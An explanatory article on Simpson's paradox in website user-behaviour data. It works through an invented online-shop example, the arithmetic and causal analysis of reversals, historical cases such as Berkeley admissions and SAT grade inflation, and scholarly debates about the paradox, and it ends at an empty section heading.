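# Simpson's paradox in user behaviour data: reversals by time period and by hidden intent

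## What Simpson's paradox is and the arithmetic behind it

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association that holds in every group of a population disappears or reverses once the groups are combined. It appears in medical data, university admissions and website user data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a case from early Covid-19 figures, in which the overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, although the rate within every age group was higher in China. This can happen without any counting errors, because the two countries' patients differed in age and the overall rates reflected that difference along with any others between the countries.

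Suppose an online shop wants to know whether visitors who read product reviews are more likely to buy. It counts 800 visitors, half of whom read reviews, and somehow also knows what each visitor came for.

| | Review readers who purchase | Non-readers who purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Came to buy | 80 of 100 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Looking around | 30 of 300 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All visitors | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 215 of 400 (53.75%) |

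Readers buy more often than non-readers, both among visitors who came to buy and among those who were looking around. Across all visitors, however, readers buy about half as often as non-readers. An analyst who saw only the bottom row could easily advise the shop to hide its reviews.

The bottom row shows pooled rates, which are computed over all groups together. In this report, a reversal means that the pooled association has the opposite sign to the association in every group, as it does in the shop's data.

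### Taking the gap apart

Every pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and the weights are the groups' shares. Only a quarter of the readers came to buy, against three quarters of the non-readers, so:

Readers: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

Non-readers: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 5% = 53.75%

The two lines differ in both their rates and their weights. The difference between the totals therefore reflects both how readers compare with non-readers who had the same purpose and how many people in each group had each purpose.

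To separate them, imagine that the readers keep their own purchase rates but arrive in the non-readers' proportions, three quarters of them to buy. Their pooled rate would then be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10%, or 62.5%. That is 8.75 points above the non-readers, and since both sides now have the same mix of visitors, the 8.75 points can come only from differences inside the groups. This is the within-group effect. Now give the readers back their real mix. Their rate falls from 62.5% to 27.5%, a drop of 35 points, and nothing has changed except the groups' shares. This is the mix effect. The two add up to the observed gap:

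+8.75 − 35 = −26.25 points

The split depends a little on the weights used for the within-group part. The same gap divides into +6.25 and −32.5 with the readers' shares, and into +7.5 and −33.75 with the average of the two sets of shares. No choice is uniquely correct, so analysts should state which weights they used. In the shop, the within-group effect is positive under any weights, because the effects in both groups (+10 and +5) are positive. The choice can matter a great deal when the effects have opposite signs. If reading went with 10 more points among those who came to buy and 20 fewer among those looking around, the within-group effect would be +2.5 with the non-readers' weights and −12.5 with the readers' weights. An association that differs in size or sign between groups is called effect modification. It can mislead even without a reversal, because a single summary number hides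 the difference between groups, whatever the weights.

The within-group effect is also only descriptive. Among visitors who came to buy, those who read reviews may have been keener than those who didn't, in which case an analyst can learn little about what reviews do from the 10-point difference between them. Whether a grouping gets an analyst closer to the effect of reading depends on what causes what, which the table doesn't show.

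The same split can be applied to real data. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives figures from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz on Canadian families in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). Families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived, against 6.1% of the English-speaking ones. With the English-speaking families' shares as weights, the within-group effect is about +0.17 children and the mix effect about −0.27. The pooled figures are correct for comparing the two language groups across Canada, and are misleading only if a reader takes them as a comparison of families living in the same part of the country.

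### Trends, and what a reversal needs

Much of the interest in user data lies in trends: how an outcome changes with time, with experience, or with the number of times someone has seen a message. The same split works there. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend*, derived it for data from social platforms. In the simplest case there are two groups. Let x be the predictor, say the month. Write m₁(x) and m₂(x) for the groups' average outcomes at x, and p₁(x) and p₂(x) for their shares at x. The pooled average is

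M(x) = p₁(x)·m₁(x) + p₂(x)·m₂(x)

and the product rule of calculus gives its slope, with a dash for the rate of change:

M′(x) = [p₁·m₁′ + p₂·m₂′] + [p₁′·m₁ + p₂′·m₂]

The first bracket is the within-group term, which weights each group's own trend by the group's share. The second is the mix term, which holds the groups' outcomes fixed while their shares change. Additional groups add more products of the same kind, and if the grouping variable is continuous, integrals replace the sums.

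Suppose a shop's purchase rate is 70% for visitors who came to buy and 5% for the rest, and both rates are rising by half a point a month. Meanwhile, an advertising campaign is bringing in more people who are only browsing, so the share of visitors who came to buy is falling by two points a month. The within-group term is +0.5. The mix term is −0.02 × 70 + 0.02 × 5, or −1.3. The pooled rate therefore falls by 0.8 points a month, even though the rate in each group is rising.

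What a reversal requires now follows with very little extra work. The shares always add up to one, so whatever one group's share gains the other's loses, and p₂′ equals −p₁′. The mix term becomes

p₁′ · (m₁ − m₂)

The left-hand factor is zero if the groups' shares do not change with the predictor, and the right-hand factor is zero if the outcome is the same in both groups. In either case the mix term disappears and the pooled slope is a weighted average of the groups' slopes, which cannot be negative when those slopes are positive. A reversal therefore requires both that the grouping variable is related to the predictor and that the outcome differs between the groups. Alipourfard and colleagues reach the same two conditions for any number of groups.

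In the comparison of readers with non-readers, the mix effect is again the difference in shares times the difference in rates. It is (0.25 − 0.75) × (80 − 10) = −35 with the readers' rates and (0.25 − 0.75) × (70 − 5) = −32.5 with the non-readers' rates. Either calculation is a valid way to split the total difference, so a reversal is impossible if either difference in rates is zero. The second condition is therefore stricter here, requiring that both readers and non-readers purchase at different rates in the two groups. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove this as a theorem about tables of counts.

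Even when the conditions are met, a reversal occurs only if the mix effect opposes the within-group effect and is larger. In the shop, it opposes the within-group effect because a smaller share of readers than of non-readers came to buy. If that share had been larger among readers, the mix effect would have exaggerated their advantage. The size of the mix effect is limited because a pooled rate always lies within the range of its group rates. If the readers' worst group had purchased more often than the non-readers' best group, readers would have been ahead overall whatever the group sizes. In the shop the ranges overlap widely, since non-readers who came to buy purchased far more often (70%) than readers who were looking around (10%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whenever the rates overlap like this, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal.

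Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose overall but fell by 7 to 12 points among students with any given school grade from A+ down to C. Over the same period, the share of students with some kind of A rose from 31% to 41%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation. As teachers mark more generously, each grade loses its best students to the grade above, so its average score drops even if no student has become any worse. The trends within the groups would mislead here, and the pooled trend is the better guide.

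### Why equal shares protect a comparison

If the first condition fails, there is no reversal. If half of the readers and half of the non-readers come to buy, and all four purchase rates stay as before, the pooled rates are 45% and 37.5%. The gap of 7.5 points lies between the group gaps of 5 and 10, as one would expect. The proportion of each purpose has to be the same among readers and non-readers, but the number of readers can differ from the number of non-readers.

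In a large sample, random assignment makes the mix of visitors nearly the same in each group. If the shop showed reviews to a randomly chosen half of its visitors, those who came to buy would make up nearly the same share of both halves, even if the shop could not tell which visitors they were. Observational data lacks this protection because visitors choose whether to read reviews, and their reasons for coming affect that choice.

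Even with equal shares, pooling can change the size of an odds ratio, a measure many studies report. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not, and an odds ratio divides one side's odds by the other's. In the version of the shop with equal shares, the odds ratio for readers against non-readers is about 1.71 among those who came to buy and 2.11 among those looking around. Pooled, it is 1.36, which is lower than in either group even though both sides contain exactly the same mix of visitors. The direction stays the same, as it must with equal shares. An analyst who finds that an odds ratio shrinks on pooling therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the groups' shares were out of balance. Differences in rates do not have this problem, because with equal shares the pooled difference always lies within the range of the group differences.

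### Reversal and its relatives

The literature uses the name "Simpson's paradox" for several patterns. The shop example can produce most of them if we vary only the share of readers who came to buy, keeping all four purchase rates and the non-readers' pooled rate of 53.75% fixed.

| Readers who came to buy | Readers' pooled rate | Gap to non-readers | Compared with the group gaps (+10 and +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
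| 90% | 73% | +19.25 | Larger than both |
| 75% | 62.5% | +8.75 | Between them |
| 65% | 55.5% | +1.75 | Smaller than both |
| 62.5% | 53.75% | 0 | Association gone |
| 25% | 27.5% | −26.25 | Reversal |

The broadest category is the amalgamation paradox, which covers any pooled association stronger than the strongest group association or weaker than the weakest. Every row of the table qualifies except the one with equal shares, and the bottom row, a full reversal, is the most extreme case. An analyst who looks only for changes of sign will miss the first and third rows, where the pooled gap has the right sign but is badly wrong for both groups.

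Pooling can also create an association that is absent within each group. Suppose reading made no difference, and 80% of the users who came to buy made a purchase, compared with 10% of everyone else. With the original shares, the pooled rate would be 27.5% for readers and 62.5% for non-readers. This 35-point gap is entirely a mix effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of people who sleep in their clothes and wake up with headaches. The association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

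Definitions of Simpson's paradox differ in which cases they include. With two groups and one pooled table, each of which can show "higher", "equal" or "lower", there are 27 combinations, and Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay sorted them all. They count four as Simpson's paradox, of which two are full reversals and two are cases where both groups show a clear preference in the same direction but the pooled table shows none. They exclude associations that appear only on pooling, because the groups had no preference to lose. A 1991 definition by the statistician Yashaswini Mittal admits 15 of the 27, including the unsurprising case where all three tables show no difference. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, by Dong, Cai and Zhao, includes associations that emerge as well as those that reverse or disappear. Exact equalities are rare in real counts, so for most data the definitions pick out the same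 cases. The size of the mix effect is more useful for interpreting a website's figures than whether they count as Simpson's paradox.

The arithmetic of a reversal contains no contradiction. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes the reversal, which is a fact about proportions, from the paradox, which is the disbelief it provokes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, argues that people read such tables causally. They sense that a drug that is bad for men and bad for women can't be good for people overall, and they are right, provided that taking the drug does not change the relative sizes of the groups. In the terms used above, this condition means that the mix effect is zero.

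Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and several co-authors disagree. They point out that a reversal is just as startling when red and blue marbles are poured from two bags into a box, where no causation is involved. In their survey, only 12% of students knew that the order of the ratios within the groups doesn't determine their order in the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this shows that people are fooled but doesn't explain why. The disagreement is about psychology, and everyone involved accepts the arithmetic.

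### From Pearson to Blyth

Statisticians knew about the effect of pooling long before it was called Simpson's paradox. In 1899 Karl Pearson and two co-workers described it for measured quantities. If two records each show no correlation between two variables, combining them will create a correlation unless at least one of the variables has the same mean in both records. The requirement that both means differ is the pair of conditions derived above in another form.

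Four years later, in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, George Udny Yule considered characteristics that a person either has or lacks. Yule imagined an attribute that nobody inherits, but that half of all fathers and half of all sons have, compared with a tenth of mothers and daughters. Among 100 father-and-son pairs, both members would have the attribute by chance in 25. Among 100 mother-and-daughter pairs, both would have it in 1. When the records are pooled, 26 of the 60 parents with the attribute (43%) have a child who shares it, although only 30% of all the children have it. An investigator looking at the pooled records would wrongly conclude that the attribute is inherited.

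Yule then derived a general formula for the size of the illusion. Suppose an attribute of the parent and an attribute of the child are unrelated inside each group. In the pooled record, the surplus of pairs with both attributes, over the number expected under independence, is then proportional to the product of two other surpluses. One measures how strongly the parent's attribute is associated with the group, and the other measures the same for the child's attribute. In the example, each of these two surpluses is 20. Multiplying them together and by the 200 pairs, then dividing by the product of the two group sizes, gives 8, which is the difference between the 26 pairs in the record and the 18 expected under independence. There is no illusion if either of the two surpluses is zero.

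A new but ineffective antitoxin would look like a cure if women died of the disease more often than men and doctors gave the antitoxin mostly to men. Giving it to the same proportion of both sexes prevents this error, and Yule called doing so an essential rule for such experiments.

In Pearson's and Yule's examples, pooling the data created or removed an association but did not reverse its sign. Pearl credits the first published reversal to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose 1934 logic textbook included one in an exercise on tuberculosis death rates in New York and Richmond, Virginia.

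Edward Simpson's paper of 1951, which gave the paradox its name, does not contain a full reversal either. Its table has 52 patients:

| | Treated who recovered | Untreated who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Treatment is associated with better recovery among men and among women, but with no difference when the two groups are combined. Men recover more often than women, and they make up a smaller share of the treated patients than of the untreated. Weighted by the shares of men and women among the untreated, the within-group effect is +4.4 points. The mix effect, which comes from the smaller share of men among the treated, is −4.4 points, so the two cancel exactly.

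Simpson used the same numbers to describe two situations. For the 52 patients, he thought the separate tables gave the sensible reading, since a treatment good for men and good for women can hardly be worthless. He preferred the combined table when the numbers described 52 playing cards, with two features that are unrelated in the full pack and become associated only when someone sorts the cards by a third. Keiding and Clayton (2015), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, suggest that this may be the real Simpson's paradox, that the same table has a different right answer depending on what its numbers describe. They remark that Simpson's abstract reads like a restatement of Yule and that the subtler point is in the body of the paper. By Pearl's account, that point went unnoticed for thirty years, until Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick took it up in 1981.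 Colin Blyth had called the reversal a paradox in a 1972 article, and the name stayed.

### What a behaviour log holds

Pearson, Yule and Simpson knew which group each patient belonged to, because their records listed each patient as a man or a woman. A behaviour log, the file in which a website stores what its users do, has no column for why a person came. A basic entry records a user, an action and a time, for example that account 5512 opened the review page at 20:14. It may also include details such as the product or the device. The shop's table above included the users' reasons for coming only because the example supplied them. From the log alone, an analyst could fill in only the bottom row.

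Some groupings do come from timestamps. A session is a run of actions by one user without a long break, and the analyst has to choose how long a break ends a session. In a study of the question-and-answer platform Stack Exchange, Alipourfard and colleagues started a new session whenever more than 100 minutes passed between two of a user's answers, and they note that the exact threshold made no difference to their results. A cohort consists of the users who joined in the same period, such as March 2024. Tenure is the time since a user joined. The two are easy to confuse because on any single day they carry the same information. In March 2026, for example, everyone in the March 2024 cohort has a tenure of two years. But a user's tenure grows over time, while their cohort stays the same.

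The remaining terms describe things the log does not record. Intent is what a user wants from a particular visit or session, such as "came to buy" or "looking around". A goal is the end state a user is trying to reach, possibly over many sessions, and a plan is an ordered set of steps towards it.

Suppose a customer of the shop has the goal of furnishing a flat by September. The plan is to measure the rooms, compare desks, read reviews of three of them, wait for payday and order one. On the first three evenings the customer reads reviews and buys nothing. On the fourth, the customer buys a desk without looking at the reviews. A table that counts sessions would correctly show three sessions with reviews and no purchase, and one with a purchase and no reviews. It would also be correct to record the intent on the first three evenings as looking around. But all four sessions were part of the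 same purchase, and the reviews may well have decided it.

Each of these terms marks a level at which someone might draw a conclusion, and errors tend to start when an analyst uses a figure from one level to answer a question about another. Kievit and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, locate the risk in moving from a population to its subgroups, from a subgroup to an individual, or from differences between people at one moment to changes in a person over time. Analysts can recompute figures by session, cohort or tenure because the log contains the times, but they have to get intent, goal and plan from another source or infer them from the actions.

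## How to decide which grouping answers the question

Splitting the shop's visitors by purpose reversed the comparison between review readers and non-readers, but finer groupings are not always the better guide. With the SAT scores, the pooled trend was more informative. To choose between them, an analyst has to ask how the grouping variable relates to the supposed cause and to the outcome. The diagrams below help to keep track of these relationships, with arrows running from causes to their effects.

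### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Suppose that visitors arrive at the shop already knowing what they want:

Reading ← Intent → Purchase

Intent is a confounder when it influences both the supposed cause, reading reviews, and the outcome, buying. Visitors who come to buy may skip the reviews because they have already done their research, and they are more likely to buy whether or not they read them. The pooled comparison therefore mixes any effect of reading reviews with the effect of intent. Comparing visitors with the same intent separates the two.

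Now suppose that visitors arrive undecided and the reviews help to settle what they want:

Reading → Intent → Purchase

Here intent is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. A visitor who reads in a review that a desk wobbles may give up on buying it and just look around. That lost sale is part of the reviews' effect, but an analyst will miss it by comparing only readers who still want to buy with non-readers who want to buy.

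A collider is a variable that two others influence. Pearl uses two coin tosses to illustrate the trouble it causes. The tosses are independent, but once a witness reports at least one tail, the second coin must be a tail if the first is a head, and has even odds if the first is a tail.

The same thing can happen in the shop. Let half of its 800 visitors read reviews and half be ready to buy, with no relation between the two. Anyone who reads or is ready to buy opens an account, and nobody else does:

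Reading → Account ← Readiness to buy

Of the 600 account holders, 400 are readers, and half of those are ready to buy. The other 200 are non-readers, and all of them are ready to buy, because that was their only reason to open an account. An analyst who studied only account holders would find that readers are less likely to be ready to buy, even though reading and readiness to buy are unrelated in the shop as a whole.

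### The back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion turns these cases into a general rule. A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path that starts with an arrow into the supposed cause is a back-door path, and it can produce an association even if the cause does nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule, a set of variables is sufficient for estimating an effect if

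1. the supposed cause influences none of them, directly or indirectly, and
2. together they block every back-door path.

Holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed blocks the path through it. A collider blocks the path through it unless the collider or one of its effects is held fixed.

When a set Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the effect of X on Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z), summed over the values z

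The expression do(X) stands for making X happen, as opposed to picking out the cases in which it happened anyway. The ordinary pooled rate weights the group rates by the groups' shares among those who did X. The formula uses the shares in the whole population, because that is the mix there would be if everyone did X. In the shop, 400 of the 800 visitors came to buy, so each weight is one half:

If everyone read: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

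If nobody read: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 5% = 37.5%

If intent comes before reading, and nothing else influences both reading and purchase, reading the reviews raises the purchase rate by 7.5 percentage points, even though readers overall buy about half as often as non-readers.

The second of those assumptions is strong. If the keener visitors among those who came to buy also read more, a back-door path through keenness stays open, and neither the split figures nor the pooled ones give the effect. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay point out that no published example of the paradox has this form, and they wonder whether it is only a mathematical possibility. But authors tend to pick examples with a clear answer. Behaviour logs contain few of the reasons behind users' actions, so open back-door paths are probably common in them.

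Nor does timing settle whether to adjust. Take a visitor's newsletter subscription, which dates from before the visit. Suppose that people who enjoy reading tend to subscribe, and so do people with money to spend on furniture:

Reading ← Enjoys reading → Subscription ← Money to spend → Purchase

Reading reviews has no effect on the subscription. But the subscription is a collider, so this path stays closed unless an analyst splits the visitors by subscription. Pearl uses an abstract diagram of this shape to show that knowing the order of events is not enough to choose a grouping. Session length, which analysts often group by, is doubtful for related reasons.

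Adding more variables does not guarantee the right answer. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. Each new variable can reverse the last result, and the data alone do not show where to stop. Pearl proposes a way to test whether a causal diagram can show this. One person programs a causal story that generates a reversal and reveals only the story. Another person draws the diagram and uses the criterion to choose the right table. A simulated randomised trial then checks the choice.

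### Two stories for one table

The answer changes if the reviews shape intent. Visitors arrive undecided, half of them happen to read reviews, and the shop records what each visitor wants afterwards. A quarter of the readers end up wanting to buy, against three quarters of the non-readers. Intent now fails the first condition because reading influences it, and there is no back-door path to block, provided that nothing influences both reading and purchase. The pooled figures then give the total effect of reading, through all routes, as 27.5% − 53.75% = −26.25 percentage points, so the advice to hide the reviews, which looked like a mistake, would be right.

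The shop's table fits both stories equally well. In one, half of the visitors come to buy, and a quarter of those read. In the other, half of the visitors read, and a quarter of those end up wanting to buy. Both stories give 100 readers who want to buy among the 800 visitors, and the other cells match too. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, makes the same point about a treatment, blood pressure and recovery. The joint probabilities factor just as well with the arrows reversed, so an analyst can't tell from a fitted model whether the treatment led to recovery or recovery led to the treatment.

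The shop could test which story is true by getting a random half of its visitors to read the reviews. Readers would then buy more often than non-readers in the first story (45% against 37.5%) and much less often in the second (27.5% against 53.75%). In practice both stories may be partly true, because people arrive with an intent and reading then changes it. In that case the analyst should adjust for visitors' intent on arrival, perhaps by asking them about it when they arrive, but not for their later intent.

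With a mediator, the analyst also has to choose which effect to measure. In a well-known example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent clots by preventing pregnancy, which causes them. The total effect includes both routes, while isolating the chemical route requires holding pregnancy fixed. A 2015 philosophy thesis by S. Memetea argued that the paradox remains unresolved until the analyst knows which of these effects to pursue. Pearl replied that nobody is surprised when a direct effect and a total effect have opposite signs. Smallpox inoculation, for example, killed some people but reduced deaths overall. Pearl also thinks investigators are fairly good at knowing what they want to find out. That may be so, but the choice can matter a good deal, as it did at Berkeley.

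### SAT scores and grade inflation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table, the average verbal SAT score rises from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002 but falls in every school-grade band. The average for students with a B, about half of the total, falls from 486 to 479. Weighting the band averages by each band's share of students gives overall averages of roughly 503 and 507, so the reversal remains, but the rise is about 4 points rather than the 15 in the table. With the 1992 shares as weights, the within-group effect is about −8 points and the mix effect about +12.

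Four imaginary students show how grade inflation produces this pattern. Two with scores of 620 and 580 have As, and two with 540 and 460 have Bs, so the averages are 600 and 500. A more generous teacher then gives the student with 540 an A. The A average falls to 580 and the B average to 460, while every score, and the overall average of 550, stays the same. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) describes the reverse case in medicine, known as the Will Rogers phenomenon. Better detection moves mildly ill people from the healthy group to the sick group. Both groups then appear to live longer, although nobody has received better treatment.

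As a diagram, the SAT case looks like this:

Year → Grade ← Attainment → SAT score

The year influences grades because marking standards drift, and what students have learned influences both their grades and their scores. Grade is therefore a collider, and comparing B students in 1992 with B students in 2002 compares people with different attainment. The table does not prove that this happened, but the fall in every band is what grade inflation would produce. If standards had held steady and students had simply improved, we would expect more As and unchanged averages within the bands.

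The pooled trend correctly describes the people who took the SAT. It doesn't show whether schools improved, because the kind of student who takes the test may also have changed over the ten years.

### Admissions at Berkeley

In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to the totals that the economist Aris Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, reproduces. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which draws on a statistics textbook, gives figures for the six largest departments:

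| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women did better in four departments and men in two, so this famous example is not a full reversal. The pooled gap arose because just over half of the men applied to department A or B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants, while only 7% of the women applied to either.

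The University of Pennsylvania page weights each department's admission rate by that department's share of all applicants, using the same weights for both sexes, and gets averages of 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's four-point lead comes from department A. Across the other five departments, the same method gives men and women almost the same average.

The calculation is the one in the adjustment formula, but department is not a confounder here. Applying to a department doesn't change anyone's sex, while sex may well influence where people apply:

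Sex → Department → Admission, together with Sex → Admission

Department is a mediator, so the two sets of figures are useful for different questions. The pooled gap reflects the total effect of sex on admission, including whatever leads men and women to apply to different departments. The departmental figures bear on the direct effect, that is, whether a department treated a woman differently from a comparable man.

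Accusations of discrimination usually concern the direct effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Black job candidate who lacks a qualification because of earlier racial discrimination. If the employer would have turned down a white candidate with the same qualifications, the employer has not discriminated, even though the candidate's race indirectly led to the rejection. Dong and colleagues add that the direct effect covers only bias in the admissions process, so it does not measure structural sexism.

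Even the direct effect needs an assumption that the table can't supply. Applicants' preparation probably influences both where they apply and whether they get in:

Sex → Department ← Preparation → Admission

Department is a collider on this path, and splitting by department opens the path. If the 108 women who applied to department A were exceptionally well prepared, their admission rate could have been 20 percentage points higher than the men's even if the department held them to a higher standard.

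In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a method for dividing a change in a business metric among its sources, and they test it on the Berkeley admissions data. Of the 14.2-point gap between men's and women's admission rates, the method assigns 6.8 points to department A and 6.0 to department B. They conclude that the gap came from where people applied and not from bias in the departments. The parts add up to the gap, but that doesn't rule out bias, because departments biased against women could have produced the same counts if the women who applied were better prepared than the men.

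### The sure-thing principle

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing. Savage generalised this as the sure-thing principle. If a person would prefer one act to another on learning that an event has occurred, and also on learning that it has not, they should prefer that act without knowing whether it has occurred.

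Colin Blyth's 1972 article used Simpson's paradox to argue against the sure-thing principle. His argument uses a bet, which can be applied to the shop's visitors. A gambler can bet a dollar that a randomly chosen reader made a purchase, or that a randomly chosen non-reader did. On learning that the visitor came to buy, the gambler would rather have bet on a reader (80% against 70%), and the same is true if the visitor was looking around (10% against 5%). The principle therefore recommends betting on a reader. Yet a gambler who doesn't know the visitor's purpose wins 27.5% of the time with a reader and 53.75% with a non-reader.

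The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a simpler case in 1982. In it, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would help the Democrat, who the businessman thinks would be a disaster for the city. He would buy after the election whoever had won, but he may sensibly refuse to buy before it. Jeffrey concluded that the principle applies only if the event is statistically independent of the act. Pearl considers this condition too strict because it would exclude every study in which people choose their own treatment. He excludes only events that the act itself makes more or less likely. In his causal version, an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subpopulation also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change each subpopulation's share of the whole.

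This follows from the arithmetic of equal shares. Blyth's game violates the proviso, because betting on a reader lowers the chance that the person drawn came to buy, from three in four to one in four. Blyth told Pearl in 2015 that the game had worried Savage at first, but that Savage later denied it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is a counterexample to the original principle, but not to the causal version.

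In the shop example, if reviews raise purchases in both groups without changing intent, they must also raise purchases overall. If reviews do change intent, overall purchases might not rise even if they rise in both groups.

### Why the reversal surprises people

Pearl argues that the reversal surprises people because they rely on the causal principle, reading the rates as effects and taking the proviso for granted. If the mistake were only arithmetic, Pearl argues, it would have stopped puzzling people long ago. Students who expect the average of a product to equal the product of the averages drop the idea after a few counterexamples, whereas this reversal has occupied statisticians and philosophers for more than a century.

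The rival account is that the mistake is in the arithmetic itself. Bandyopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *The logic of Simpson's paradox*, separate three questions: why the reversal seems paradoxical, how to analyse it, and how to proceed when it occurs. They answer the first two without mentioning causes and think the third has no single answer. Their evidence is the marbles and the student survey. Since the survey question was about ratios, not treatments, it is decent evidence that people can go wrong without any causal story. It doesn't show that causal beliefs play no part when the story is about a drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that this account, unlike Pearl's, doesn't identify a sound piece of reasoning that the students were misapplying.

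Dong and colleagues accept the marbles example as a logically valid counterexample to Pearl but give it little weight, because it depends on a strong accidental association of a kind that rarely occurs in practice. They think Pearl is more vulnerable to reversals that do call for a causal analysis but involve no confounding. These can come from chance, badly chosen composite variables, or individuals who influence one another. Chance matters most in small samples, so an analyst who finds a reversal among a few dozen users should suspect noise before looking for a cause.

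Experiments have not settled why the reversal seems paradoxical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people find reasoning about three variables hard even with clear hints that the third one matters, and they do better with a causal model, statistical training or strong motivation. Both accounts fit these findings. A sharper test would use a treatment that slightly changes the groups' shares, so that Pearl's proviso fails. The philosopher Branden Fitelson, who has a third account of the paradox, conjectures that some such cases would still seem paradoxical, in a passage cited in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Simpson's Paradox*. If he is right, that would count against Pearl's explanation.

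Spanos argues that many famous cases contain no reversal, because the pooled result was never trustworthy. Every estimate assumes a statistical model, and in these cases the pooled model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions are false for the data. In one example, 50 men and 50 women report their income and years of schooling. Income falls by $474 for each extra year of schooling in the pooled regression, but rises by $409 for men and $675 for women in separate regressions. The pooled model assumes that its errors average zero throughout, but they are mostly positive for one sex and negative for the other. The same argument applies to Berkeley's pooled admission rates, which treat all applicants of the same sex as having the same chance of admission.

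Pearl objects that these checks cannot decide which grouping is right. The same numbers can describe patients grouped by sex, where the split table is right, or by blood pressure after treatment, where the pooled table is right, so a test that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if different group averages were enough to make a model misspecified, there could be no real differences in effect between groups. These replies seem strong. Berkeley's pooled admission rate of 44% for men is also accurate whatever one assumes about the applicants' chances.

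Spanos's method is more persuasive for data collected over time. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate both declined, with a correlation of 0.95. Once Spanos removes the trends and each year's dependence on the years before it, the correlation falls to 0.003. Two website metrics that both happen to be growing need the same check.

A third group of critics, the statisticians Keli Liu and Xiao-Li Meng, hold that avoiding the paradox only requires comparing comparable groups, which can be done without discussing causes. Pearl replies that nobody can tell which groups are comparable without causal knowledge. Liu and Meng also warn that when the paradox appears, bias is more likely to come from splitting the data too little than too much. Simpson's playing cards and the SAT bands show that splitting can also introduce bias.

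### Describing, predicting and changing

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay observe that even with the same data and the same context, the right table can depend on what someone wants to know. In the shop, the answers come out like this:

| Task | Readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the 800 visitors | 27.5% | 53.75% |
| Predict a purchase, purpose unknown | 27.5% | 53.75% |
| Predict a purchase by someone who came to buy | 80% | 70% |
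| Estimate the effect of reading, if intent comes first | 45% | 37.5% |
| Estimate the effect of reading, if it changes intent | 27.5% | 53.75% |

A description needs only correct counts and a clear statement of whom they cover. For a prediction, Christensen advises using all the information available when choosing, which may be less than the data contain. In an example from Lindley and Novick, white seeds give a high yield more often than black ones overall (50% against 40%), but less often among tall plants (60% against 70%) and among short ones (20% against 30%). A farmer choosing seeds can't know how tall the plants will grow, so he should use the overall figures and plant the white ones.

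Christensen also warns that how well a pooled figure forecasts depends on how the data were sampled. Suppose a researcher interviews 100 visitors in each of the four combinations of reading and purpose. Of the 200 readers in the sample, 90 make a purchase, or 45%. But only 27.5% of readers in the shop's ordinary traffic buy, because only a quarter of them came to buy, compared with half of the readers in the sample. Since the researcher's quota fixed that share at half, the true share has to come from other data.

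Predictions from past behaviour can also fail when the shop changes something. The 27.5% purchase rate is a good forecast for visitors who choose to read reviews. If the shop starts showing reviews to everyone, and intent comes before reading, the readers will include many more people who came to buy, and 45% of all readers will make a purchase.

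## Grouping users by when they joined

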